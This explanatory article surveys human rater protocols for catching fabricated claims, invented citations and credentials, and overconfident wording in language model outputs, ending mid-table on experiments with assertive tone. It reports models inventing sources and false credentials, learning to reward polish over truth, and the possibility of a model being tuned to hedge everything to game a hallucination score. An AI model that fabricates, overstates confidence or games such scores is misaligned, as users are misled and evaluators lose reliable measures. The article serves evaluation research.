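# Human feedback and rater protocols for detecting factual fabrication and overconfidence in language model outputs

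## What raters look for, and how their judgements are used

Some of the fluent text that language models produce is false, so developers, researchers and outside auditors ask people to judge model outputs. These raters may be crowdworkers, contractors or subject experts. Those who check facts look mainly for fabrication and overconfidence. A fabrication is a specific claim, source, quotation or credential that the model made up and presented as real. A model is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than its record of accuracy justifies.

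Suppose a user asks when Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin and gets this answer, made up for illustration:

> Fleming certainly discovered penicillin in 1931. Dr Orla Tennick, Principal Mycologist to the Royal Society, confirmed the date in her paper "The First Mould: A Chronology" (1987).

Fleming made the discovery in 1928, and neither the paper nor Dr Tennick's post exists. A rater can ask of an answer like this whether the claim is true, whether the source exists, whether the source supports the claim, and whether the stated confidence is warranted.

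An answer can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the year were corrected to 1928, the answer would give the right date but still cite an invented paper. If it kept 1931 but cited Fleming's own 1929 report on penicillin, the source would be real but could not support the date. Researchers call the link between a source and the statement attached to it "attribution". Checking attribution does not establish whether the statement is true, because a real history book with a misprint could support the false date. The word "certainly" can also be unwarranted next to a correct date, if the model is just as likely to attach it to wrong ones. Raters need to check Dr Tennick's title separately, since it makes the rest of the answer look more trustworthy.

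Real outputs look much the same. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a title, a university and a year, but none got the title or the year right.

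Hallucination is the usual term for all of these errors, but studies define it differently. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean a plausible falsehood, so a true date with an unjustified "certainly" would not count. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates factuality (correctness about the world) from faithfulness (adherence to the material the user supplied). If an article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the model's summary says the regulator rejected it, the summary is unfaithful. A summary that accurately repeats an article's mistake is faithful but false. Studies that use different definitions can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same outputs.

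### Votes, scores and error marks

Ratings come in three main forms. In a preference vote, the rater sees two answers and picks the better one, but isn't required to check facts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual interfaces as a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale with no tie option. In scoring, the rater grades a single answer, often from 1 to 5. In error marking, the rater says what is wrong with the whole answer or with each atomic claim, a single checkable statement taken from the answer.

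In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected overall scores and error marks for the same outputs. One group of crowdworkers graded overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group answered yes or no for each of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, refusals, repetition, formatting faults and misstatements of what the user had written. The error marks are much more informative. A 2 out of 5 for the penicillin answer might reflect the wrong year, the missing paper or a dislike of the style, and the number doesn't show which. A "yes" under factual error identifies the kind of problem, though only a claim-by-claim check would locate it. But error marking takes more work, and published rating rules differ on what counts as an error.

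Developers use ratings for training, evaluation and monitoring. In training, ratings change the model. In evaluation, they measure a model or check another method of measuring it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one such check. OpenAI used an automated grader, a language model with web access, to find factual errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, then had people independently judge claims that this grader had extracted. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. When OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. This gave OpenAI confidence in the grader, but it also means that the human labels were a weak standard to check it against.

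The same system card shows that the size of the measured improvement depends on what is counted. The share of claims with any factual error was 26% lower for the standard GPT-5 model than for its predecessor, GPT-4o, while the share of answers with at least one major error was 44% lower.

Monitoring means collecting judgements from a product already in use, through thumbs-up buttons or an occasional request to choose between two answers. It can also supply training data. OpenAI continuously trained GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that handles each query, on signals that included users' preference rates, their switches between models, and measured correctness.

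Many developers now use language models as well as people to produce preference data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. For factual accuracy, it looks doubtful that human data has low bias. Lambert also lists length, formatting and agreement with the user's beliefs among the things that sway preference data, and none of them has much to do with whether a statement is true.

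### How a vote becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that a model of human ratings scores highly. Lambert sets out the basic recipe in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model that can follow users' requests.
2. They collect preference votes on pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model. This is typically another language model, adapted so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer.
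3. The language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the last step, people don't read most of the answers. The reward model scores them instead, using what it has learned from the raters' votes.

The link between votes and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise contests. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

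P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Let A be the penicillin answer above and B a plainer answer: "Probably 1928, though I have no source to hand." If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the fabricated answer is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability because the formula uses only the difference, so no fixed score means "true" or "acceptable".

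Training adjusts the scores to make the observed votes more probable. The penalty for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the response the rater picked. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. A vote for B therefore changes the two scores more, and in the opposite direction.

This calculation leaves out the rater's reason. One person may choose A because it names a source, another because it sounds sure of itself, and a third because the word "probably" in B is irritating. The dataset records all three choices identically, as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Lambert notes that developers also tend to reduce the five-point or eight-point scale to a binary signal before training, which removes the strength of the preference. He adds that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative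 without being correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong."

Many votes together do carry some information about raters' reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes reward modelling as inferring a scalar explanation from many comparisons. If true answers win consistently across thousands of pairs, the reward model can learn whatever features of the text go with truth. But an ordinary reward model doesn't look anything up, and the text alone shows confident wording and correctly formatted citations more readily than whether a cited paper exists. Where raters reward both truth and polish, the model therefore probably learns to reward polish more easily.

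What a reward model learns from comparisons depends on how the winners were chosen, so this problem doesn't come from the formula itself. In mathematics, for example, developers can automatically build pairs in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is incorrect, and the same formula then trains a reward model on correctness.

### Measuring the raters

How many errors raters catch matters whether their ratings are used for training or evaluation. For example, two raters might review the same 100 claims, 10 of which are false, and each flag the ones they believe are false.

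| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only rater 1 flags | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Only rater 2 flags | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Neither flags | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Error recall is the share of real errors that a rater flags. Rater 1 flags 4 of the 10 false claims, a recall of 40%, and rater 2 flags 3, a recall of 30%. Error precision is the share of flags that point to real errors. Rater 1's precision is 4 out of 8, or 50%, and rater 2's is 3 out of 9, or 33%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items that a rater accepts as right, here 60% and 70%. Some papers call it the false positive rate, counting "accepted as right" as the positive result. This rate equals 100% minus recall when a rater must either flag or accept every item, but it can be lower when the rater may also answer "unsure".

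The two raters both flagged 1 claim and both passed 84, so they agreed on 85 of the 100. Each of them still missed most of the errors, and 4 of the claims they both passed are false. Because nine in ten claims are true, two raters who flag little will agree often whatever their skill. If neither rater flagged anything, they would agree 100% of the time and have a recall of zero.

Chance-corrected measures of inter-rater agreement try to allow for this. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) reviews the main ones. Cohen's kappa is (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Rater 1 flags 8% of claims and rater 2 flags 9%, so P_e is 0.08 × 0.09 + 0.92 × 0.91, about 0.844. Kappa is roughly 0.04, barely above chance. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but works with any number of raters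 and with missing labels.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) reports a real case similar to the one in the table. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers marked errors in each section of chatbot answers to health questions. Pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time, but alpha was about 0.15. Both raters had marked no error in 82% of the pairs, and both had marked one in only 2%. Individual raters also missed most of the errors that later reviewers confirmed.

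However, a low kappa does not prove that the rating was bad, because kappa can be low when one label dominates, even if raters agree on most items. For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters each endorsed 95% of the items and agreed on 90.4%. Because the labels were so unbalanced, the agreement expected by chance was 90.5%, and kappa was −0.011. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is steadier when one label dominates, was 0.894 on the same labels. For the 100 claims above, AC1 is about 0.82 and kappa is 0.04. Neither coefficient accounts for the 4 errors that both raters missed. James notes that agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that raters apply a scheme consistently, but does not establish that they measure the right thing. Measuring recall requires a separate list of the real errors, which somebody has to compile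 by checking the claims.

Raters also agree more on some kinds of error than on others. Hosking and colleagues found agreement (AC1) of 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Factual errors take more effort to find than refusals, which are obvious on reading.

### Calibration, and why one answer rarely settles it

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true. If ten of a model's claims are each labelled "90% sure", nine being true would fit the stated confidence, while only six would make the model look overconfident. Kalai and colleagues explain this with a weather forecaster analogy from a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. Among all the days with the same forecast chance of rain, it should rain on about that fraction.

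Calibration can therefore be judged only over many claims. A single claim made with 90% confidence is not enough, whether it is true or false, because a perfectly calibrated model gets one in ten such claims wrong on average. Even ten claims are few, because a calibrated model would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. Confidence expressed in ordinary words is harder to assess, since words like "probably" have no agreed numerical value.

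Complete certainty is the exception, because if "certainly" means 100%, a single false date shows it was unwarranted. For weaker expressions of confidence, a rater can judge from one answer only whether the wording goes further than the evidence the answer offers. In the penicillin example, a rater who searches for the 1987 paper and finds nothing has good grounds to mark "certainly" as unsupported, even before looking up the year.

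Declining to answer is also an expression of uncertainty, but a rating form that offers only "right" and "wrong" gives it no credit. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model ranks higher, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

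Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that includes the required confidence in the question. For example, the instructions might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident. A correct answer then earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 9. Answering improves the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above the threshold. A model with an 80% chance would lose a point on average by answering, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

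## Rating instructions: marking false claims, citations, credentials and confidence

Any scoring rule depends on people deciding which answers are right, and they decide differently unless they follow the same written instructions. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives instructions for checking sources that many later studies build on. A statement meets the paper's standard, called Attributable to Identified Sources, if a reader could truthfully put "according to this source" in front of it.

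### The "according to" test

Raters apply the test in two stages. First they see the user's question, any earlier conversation and the model's answer, but not the source, and decide whether they can understand everything in the answer. If they can't, the rating ends there. Otherwise they see the source and decide whether it supports all of the answer.

The first stage is needed because many answers mean little on their own. In one example from the instructions, the question is who plays Doug and Julie in the television series *Days of Our Lives*, and the reply is "he is played by Bill Hayes". The rater must infer from the question that "he" is Doug, and then check that fuller statement. Linguists call such a paraphrase an explicature, meaning that it keeps the original meaning but makes sense without the surrounding conversation. Raters have to form it without seeing the source. Rashkin and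 colleagues found that this was crucial for keeping raters strict, since people readily forgive a vague answer when they can fill the gaps from a document in front of them.

The second stage is strict too. If the source gives 1904 as the year New York's subway opened and the answer gives "late 1904", the answer fails. An answer also fails if the source supports only five of its six details, because raters judge the answer as a whole.

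Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to ignore whether the source is trustworthy and whether the answer addresses the question, though a fact-checker would care about both. A true statement fails if it goes beyond the source, which happens quite often. In one dataset of conversations about Wikipedia topics, only 16% of the human-written reference replies passed, because the writers had often added their own opinions and experiences. In a set of news summaries taken from journalists' own highlights, 54% of the understandable ones passed. One that failed mentioned that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its league, which the article did not. A failure therefore gives a rater reason to look further, but doesn't show that anybody made anything up.

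The test responds to what it is supposed to measure. Rashkin and colleagues trained models to answer questions from recorded conversations, giving only some of them the relevant document. Among the understandable answers, 87–88% passed when the model had the document and 22–25% passed when it did not. However, raters could flag and skip any source that needed expert knowledge, such as a table of enzyme reactions, so these figures exclude the specialised material that lay raters are most likely to misjudge.

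Careful reading also takes time. Nine full-time staff in Hyderabad, trained for this task, did the rating, and five of them judged each answer. By the end of the project, they averaged 73 seconds per conversational answer and over four minutes per news summary.

### Citation recall and citation precision

A search assistant may attach several citations to one paragraph, and some of them may be useless. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, adapted the test to answers of this kind. Their crowdworkers completed three steps for each answer:

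1. They read the answer with its citations removed and rated, on five-point scales, whether it was fluent and whether it was helpful.
2. They unticked any sentence that did not need a citation. Every statement about the outside world needs one, even "The sky is blue". Questions, commands and statements about the speaker do not.
3. They opened the pages cited for each remaining sentence and decided whether each page supported it fully, partly or not at all. They copied out the passage that justified a finding of full or partial support. Where a sentence had several citations, they also decided whether these fully supported it when taken together.

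Two scores come out of this. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that do useful work:

citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps)/N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their sentence. T_ps is the number that partly support their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations fully support it together but none does alone. Both scores measure the quality of the model's answer, while error recall and error precision measure the rater's performance.

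Take this answer, made up for illustration, with letters for its sources:

> Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 at St Mary's Hospital in London (A, B). Florey and Chain purified it at Oxford and treated their first patient in 1941 (C, D). The three men shared a Nobel Prize in 1945.

Suppose the rater opens the four pages and finds the following.

| Sentence | What the sources support | Full support together? | Citations that count |
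|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A: the year only. B: the hospital only | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Purification and first patient | C: the purification only. D: nothing | No | 0 of 2 |
| Nobel Prize | No source given | No | None to count |

Citation recall is 1 out of 3, or 33%, and citation precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Liu and colleagues combine the two into citation F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.40 here. All three sentences are true, so the low scores reflect only how little of the answer a reader could confirm from its citations. Both scores are needed because the model could raise precision to 100% by dropping C and D, without helping the reader confirm any more of the answer.

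Liu and colleagues applied the task to four search assistants as they were in February and March 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Over 1,450 queries, average citation recall was 51.5% and average citation precision was 74.5%. These numbers are long out of date as measurements of the products, but the comparison between helpfulness and citation quality still matters for designing a rating form. Raters scored helpfulness in step 1, before seeing any citations, and gave the answers an average of 4.5 out of 5. YouChat had the highest helpfulness score (4.62), the lowest precision (63.6%) and a recall of 11.1%. Bing Chat had the lowest helpfulness score (4.34) and the highest precision (89.5%).

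Across the four systems, the correlation between helpfulness and citation precision was −0.96. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, and Liu and colleagues suggest the correlation arose because some assistants copied closely from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but the text less relevant. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Still, the comparison shows that a helpfulness score can't replace checking the sources.

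### Better sources, partial support and a gap

A citation can support a statement and still be a poor choice. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, give the example of a statement about inertia that cites a science-fiction film script when a physics book would have been more credible. A rater who sees only the cited source cannot make this comparison. Xu and colleagues therefore show raters every passage the model retrieved, up to ten per question, and ask for three judgements on each sentence.

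The rater first decides whether the sentence came from the user's question, the retrieved passages, earlier sentences of the answer, or the model's own knowledge. If it came from the passages, the rater then deletes any citation that is misleading, redundant, or worse than another available source. The rater adds a citation if evidence is missing, a better source should replace a weak one, or an extra source would add credibility. Finally, the rater scores the original citations from 1 to 5. A 5 means full support with nothing missing or unnecessary, and a 1 means no support, or citations that are entirely inaccurate, irrelevant or misleading.

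The edits record why a sentence lost marks, but they are expensive to collect. Three people rated each answer independently, which cost $31.50 per answer, or $37,800 for the main batch of 1,200. They agreed fairly well on the scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77.

The first judgement, though, can miss fabrication. Xu and colleagues excuse a sentence from rating if it did not come from the retrieved passages, reasoning that the model had nothing to cite. That makes sense for "You're asking about Newton's first law". But their instructions also class unsupported facts as the model's own knowledge, so a wholly invented sentence is left out of the average too. They treat a half-invented sentence more harshly and hold that it can never earn the top score. Their example contrasts two network devices, a hub and a switch, and a passage supports only the claim about hubs. If the model split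 the two claims into separate sentences, however, the first could score 5 and the second would not count at all. Under the rules of Liu and colleagues, the second would lower citation recall.

In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) made a smaller change for medical answers. An automatic judge labels each citation as full, partial or no support, and any citation with at least partial support counts towards precision. They cite an earlier study of medical fact-checking in which the evidence only partly supported 62.4% of claims, so a stricter rule would treat many useful sources as worthless. In the penicillin example, source C would now count because it supports the purification. Precision would rise from 50% to 75%, and recall would stay at 33%. The answer and its sources are the same under both rules, so a precision figure means little unless readers know how partial support was counted.

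### Splitting an answer into atomic claims

Liu and colleagues judge whole sentences because there is no agreed definition of a single claim. But one sentence can hold several facts, some true and some false. The alternative is to break the answer into atomic claims first and check each one. A language model often does the splitting. The answer about Dr Tennick, quoted earlier, breaks into roughly seven claims:

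- Fleming discovered penicillin.
- The discovery took place in 1931.
- There is a Dr Orla Tennick.
- She was Principal Mycologist to the Royal Society.
- She wrote a paper called "The First Mould: A Chronology".
- The paper appeared in 1987.
- The paper confirms the date of the discovery.

Only the first of the 7 claims is true, so the error rate is 6 of 7, or 86%. But the rate depends on how finely the answer is split into claims. If the first two were counted as one, it would be 6 of 6. If the answer had also included three correct facts about Fleming's life, it would be 6 of 10, although the user would have received the same false information. Rashkin and colleagues avoid this problem by failing the whole answer for any unsupported detail, but then an answer with one small error scores the same as one that is entirely invented.

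The list also omits the word "certainly". If the splitter removes such words, raters who see only the list can't mark overconfidence, and if it removes "probably", a wrong but cautious guess becomes an unhedged false claim. Other context can matter even more. The guidelines of Liu and colleagues include the passage "It is the year 2300. Robots rule the earth." The second sentence needs no citation because the first makes it hypothetical. On its own, it would be a false claim about the present.

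Claims that are each true can also mislead when combined. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had raters judge news summaries as a whole, because two pieces of text may each match the source while their order, or a misplaced pronoun, changes the meaning. Suppose a source reports that a patient improved on penicillin and died after the supply ran out. "The patient died after receiving penicillin" is true, but it suggests that the drug killed him. A rater who saw only the separate claims "the patient received penicillin" and "the patient later died" would mark both as true.

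Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, point out that a single "supported" label covers different kinds of support. If a company report puts total revenue at $847.2 million, an answer can quote the figure, round it to "over $847 million", or conclude that the company is doing well. The report might support all three in some sense, but the conclusion depends on what the reader means by "well" and deserves more scrutiny than a direct quotation. They suggest that raters record the kind of support, such as quotation, paraphrase or deduction. This is still a proposal, and they acknowledge that raters would struggle to apply too many categories consistently.

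Raters can check citations in the context of the whole answer by identifying where removed citations belong. In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2025) gave raters a complete explanation of why a claim was true or false, along with its evidence. They had removed every citation to one piece of evidence, and raters had to pick out the sentences that should cite it. Where the raters' choices match the model's original citations, the attribution is probably sound. GPT-4's citations matched best, with an average F1 of about 0.74 over 100 claims. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the model may have cited the wrong evidence, the rater may have read carelessly, or two pieces of evidence may contain much the same information. The method also starts from evidence that is known to exist, so it can't detect an invented source.

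### Does the source exist, and does it match?

Models that write from memory can cite papers that don't exist. Wang and colleagues had three models cite medical sources without a search tool, and two produced citations that were incorrect, fabricated or badly formatted. The third, GPT-4o, formatted its citations consistently, but all its references predated 2018, so good formatting is not evidence that a source is real or current.

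*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) separates two checks. The reference check covers whether the cited work exists and whether its details are correct. The content check covers whether the work contains what the answer attributes to it. A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check.

A rater has to check both that a cited source exists and that it supports the claim. In one example, a model described SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", and correctly cited the 2024 paper that introduced the test. But according to that paper, the answers to the test's questions should not change over time. A rater who only looked up the title would have missed the error, because catching it requires opening the paper and finding the relevant passage.

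Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, because they had to understand the papers first. They agreed on 93.5% of the reference checks and 92.5% of the content checks. Fan and colleagues then compared automated graders with the students' final labels. Their own grader, which can open full documents, agreed with the students on 97.0% of reference checks but only 87.9% of content checks. An older method that reads only the short extracts in search results agreed on 94.0% and 81.8%. The sample is small, with ten answers from one field, but both graders did worse at checking content than at checking whether references exist, which fits with content being harder to check.

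The same two checks work for code. If an answer includes a command to install a software package, someone can look up whether the package exists, and then whether it has the function the answer calls.

Fan and colleagues treat a source that nobody can locate as a hallucinated reference. That is a little too hasty for a human rater, because a real source can be behind a paywall and a web page can disappear. Liu and colleagues' form has a separate option for these cases, "Article Not Accessible". A careful rater would mark a reference as fabricated only after checking where it ought to appear, such as the journal's contents list for the stated year or the author's list of publications. If the journal exists and the relevant issue contains no such article, the evidence of fabrication is strong.

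The hallucination rate also depends on which claims are counted. Fan and colleagues told the models to cite sources for their factual claims, and their extractor keeps only claims that come with a reference, so it can miss uncited falsehoods. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, the strongest system they tested in early 2026, hallucinated about 30% of its claims. Citation recall, as Liu and colleagues define it, penalises every uncited statement about the world, whether true or false. An auditor who wants to find both invented sources and uncited fabrications needs both measures.

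### Checking a credential

Rashkin and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues have no separate question about credentials in their instructions and treat them like any other statement. The logic of the existence and content checks carries over, but a credential joins a person to an institution, and each part can be real while the connection is false. A rater could check Dr Tennick's title in four steps:

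1. **The person.** Search for the full name together with the field, and look for traces that don't derive from the model's answer, such as publications, staff pages or obituaries.
2. **The institution.** Confirm that it exists and that it has, or once had, the post or qualification in question. The Royal Society is real, but that doesn't give it a Principal Mycologist.
3. **The public register.** For a licensed profession, look the person up with the body that grants the licence, such as the General Medical Council for doctors in the United Kingdom, and note the status and dates. Mycologists have no such register, so the institution's own records have to serve.
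4. **The link.** Establish that the record belongs to the person named in the answer, by matching the full name, field, place and dates.

Raters can easily skip the last step, and they disagree about how much proof it needs. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, a model wrote that Ann Veneman had received an award from the University of California, Davis. The source described the award but referred only to "she" and "Veneman". Three of the five raters rejected the source as support because they could not confirm that this was the same Veneman. In another example, about the charity work of the musician John Mayer, crowd raters accepted a passage that mostly used the surname alone, while two of the paper's authors, acting as experts, rejected it. Rashkin and colleagues had to write rules on when a surname is enough to identify someone.

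The stricter reading seems right for credentials. A medical register may list many doctors with the same common name, so finding a match does not show that the doctor in the answer exists. Dates also matter, because a licence that lapsed in 2010 can't support a claim to practise now.

How much a missing record proves depends on where the rater looked. If the law requires every practising doctor to be on a register, a missing name is strong evidence against a claim that the person practises there, provided the rater has the right country and spelling. Finding nothing in a web search is much weaker evidence, particularly for someone who retired before institutions put staff lists online. The form should therefore let raters choose between "confirmed", "contradicted", "not found" and "could not check", and ask them to name the record they used. If the only options were "true" and "false", some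 raters would mark obscure but real people as invented, and others would accept invented people as real.

Rating instructions need a separate rule for chatbots that claim to hold a professional licence. Under the guidelines of Liu and colleagues, sentences about "I" need no citation, so "I am a licensed therapist" would be dropped in step 2, unchecked. That exemption suits remarks like "I can't open links", but a rating form for medical or legal assistants has to require checks on claims of professional status. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a set of 827 Arabic questions for testing hallucination, does cover false self-descriptions, with 30 questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is human.

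### Wrong answers with a hedge

Alansari and Luqman also gave their raters a rule about confidence. If a model states a wrong or invented answer as fact, the raters mark a hallucination. If it expresses doubt about the same answer, or says "I don't know", they count an error but not a hallucination. Phrases like "many people believe" are an exception and do count as hallucinations. If 1931 is wrong, for example, a rater would mark "many people think it was 1931" as a hallucination, but not "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1931".

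It makes sense to separate the two kinds of mistake because "perhaps 1931" gives a user some warning to check the date, while "certainly 1931" gives none. But under the rule, an answer gets credit for the warning whether or not it was informative.

A rule that counts only unhedged errors as hallucinations can't distinguish useful hedging from indiscriminate hedging. If three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 40 wrong, a model that states every answer flatly has a hallucination rate of 40%. A second model that begins every answer with "I'm not sure, but" has a rate of 0%, and so does a third that hedges only its 40 wrong answers. A user could tell from the third model's hedges exactly which answers to distrust, but would learn nothing from the second model's, which appear on right and wrong answers alike. Because the rule doesn't penalise hedges on correct answers, a developer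 could optimise the score by making the model hedge everything.

Readers could detect whether a model had improved its score by hedging if studies also reported the share of answers that are correct and the share of correct answers that are hedged. Alansari and Luqman's main results list hallucination rates for 17 models but include neither figure. Hedging may not have distorted their comparison much, since their prompt asked for brief answers without additional details, which probably discouraged it. The problem would matter more if developers began to train or select models on the score.

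Under another of their rules, raters label a response "no hallucination" if the main answer is right but the model adds a false detail, which they record separately. An answer that gave the correct year, 1928, but cited the invented Dr Tennick in support would therefore not count towards the main hallucination rate. For someone auditing fabricated sources, the separate record would matter more than that rate.

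### Setting a price on wrong answers

The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues sets the penalty for a wrong answer in advance and lets the model choose whether to answer, so the rater doesn't have to interpret words like "perhaps". For a required confidence t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, which gives 9 points when t is 90%.

To see where the formula comes from, let p be the model's chance of being right. If it answers, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses t/(1 − t) points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is

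p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Putting both terms over the same denominator gives

(p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t)/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The denominator is positive for any t below 1, so the expected score is positive when p is greater than t and negative when p is less than t. Since declining earns 0, answering scores higher on average only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. When p equals t, answering and declining have the same expected score.

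For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The table shows what answering is worth at different levels of p.

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 70% | 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 | Answer |

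Ordinary accuracy is the case where t = 0. The penalty is then zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

The penalty changes how OpenAI's two models compare on SimpleQA. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, the older o4-mini scores 0.24 − 3 × 0.75, or −2.01 points per question, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 0.22 − 3 × 0.26, or −0.56. Both would have scored higher by declining every question. The older model leads only when t is below about 0.04, where wrong answers carry almost no penalty. The comparison is slightly unfair to both models because neither was told about the penalty before answering.

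Testing at a single threshold also reveals little about calibration. At t = 0.75, a model should answer at either 76% or 99% confidence, and a correct answer earns the same score in both cases. To check whether the model distinguishes these cases, an evaluator has to repeat the questions with different thresholds and see whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises.

Raters still have to classify each response as right, wrong or declined, which is harder when the answer is hedged. Suppose a rater gives "perhaps 1928" a full point because the date is right, but treats "perhaps 1931" as "I don't know" and gives it 0. A hedged guess then never incurs the penalty for a wrong answer. Its expected score is p, the chance that the guess is right, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than declining. For the threshold to work, raters must count any response that offers a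 date as an answer, however hedged, and give 0 only to responses that offer none.

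## Experiments on confident wording

To follow this rule, a rater has to judge the date and ignore the "perhaps" in front of it, which people find hard to do. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues ran two studies of this problem with the models of that time. They knew of no earlier work on how a model's tone affects the people who evaluate it.

### What an overall score captures

The first study covered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written references. The crowdworkers who gave overall scores had to imagine they had sent the prompt and say how happy they would be with the response. Only the separate group that marked the ten kinds of error was told to check facts, using Wikipedia or Google.

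Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts an output's overall score from its error marks:

predicted score = b − (w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + … + w_10 e_10)

Here b is the predicted score of an output with no marked errors, e_k is 1 if raters marked error k and 0 if they did not, and w_k is the number of points by which that error lowers the predicted score. The weights were fitted with a method called Lasso, which penalises large weights, so any error that adds little to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero. Six of the ten errors kept a weight above zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the predicted score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it much less. The four errors with zero weight were also the rarest.

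The low weight on factual errors has several possible explanations. Scorers may have noticed false statements and not minded them, or missed them because nobody had asked them to check. The error marks may also have been inaccurate, which would weaken any statistical link between marks and scores. The second study suggests that raters missed many of the errors.

The first study also found that raters confuse different kinds of fault. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a "distractor", a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. If the prompt asked how to make sloe gin and the response correctly explained how to repot a fern, a rater should mark it as irrelevant but not as factually wrong, because the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters scored the distractor below the other response more than 97% of the time, so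 they were paying attention. But they also marked distractors more often for factual errors and self-contradiction, neither of which depends on the prompt. They did not do this for repetition or refusals. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters first form a general impression, which then influences the harder judgements.

### Assertive and cautious answers

In the second study, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts. One told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic very well. Another told it to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. A third asked for simple language and a fourth for complex language. Including a fifth set with no added instruction, there were 1,500 outputs. Separate groups of crowdworkers again gave overall scores and marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex each output was, and their ratings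 confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone.

The instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made. Hosking and colleagues therefore labelled 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the true rates. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the figures below exclude refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the authors |
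|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

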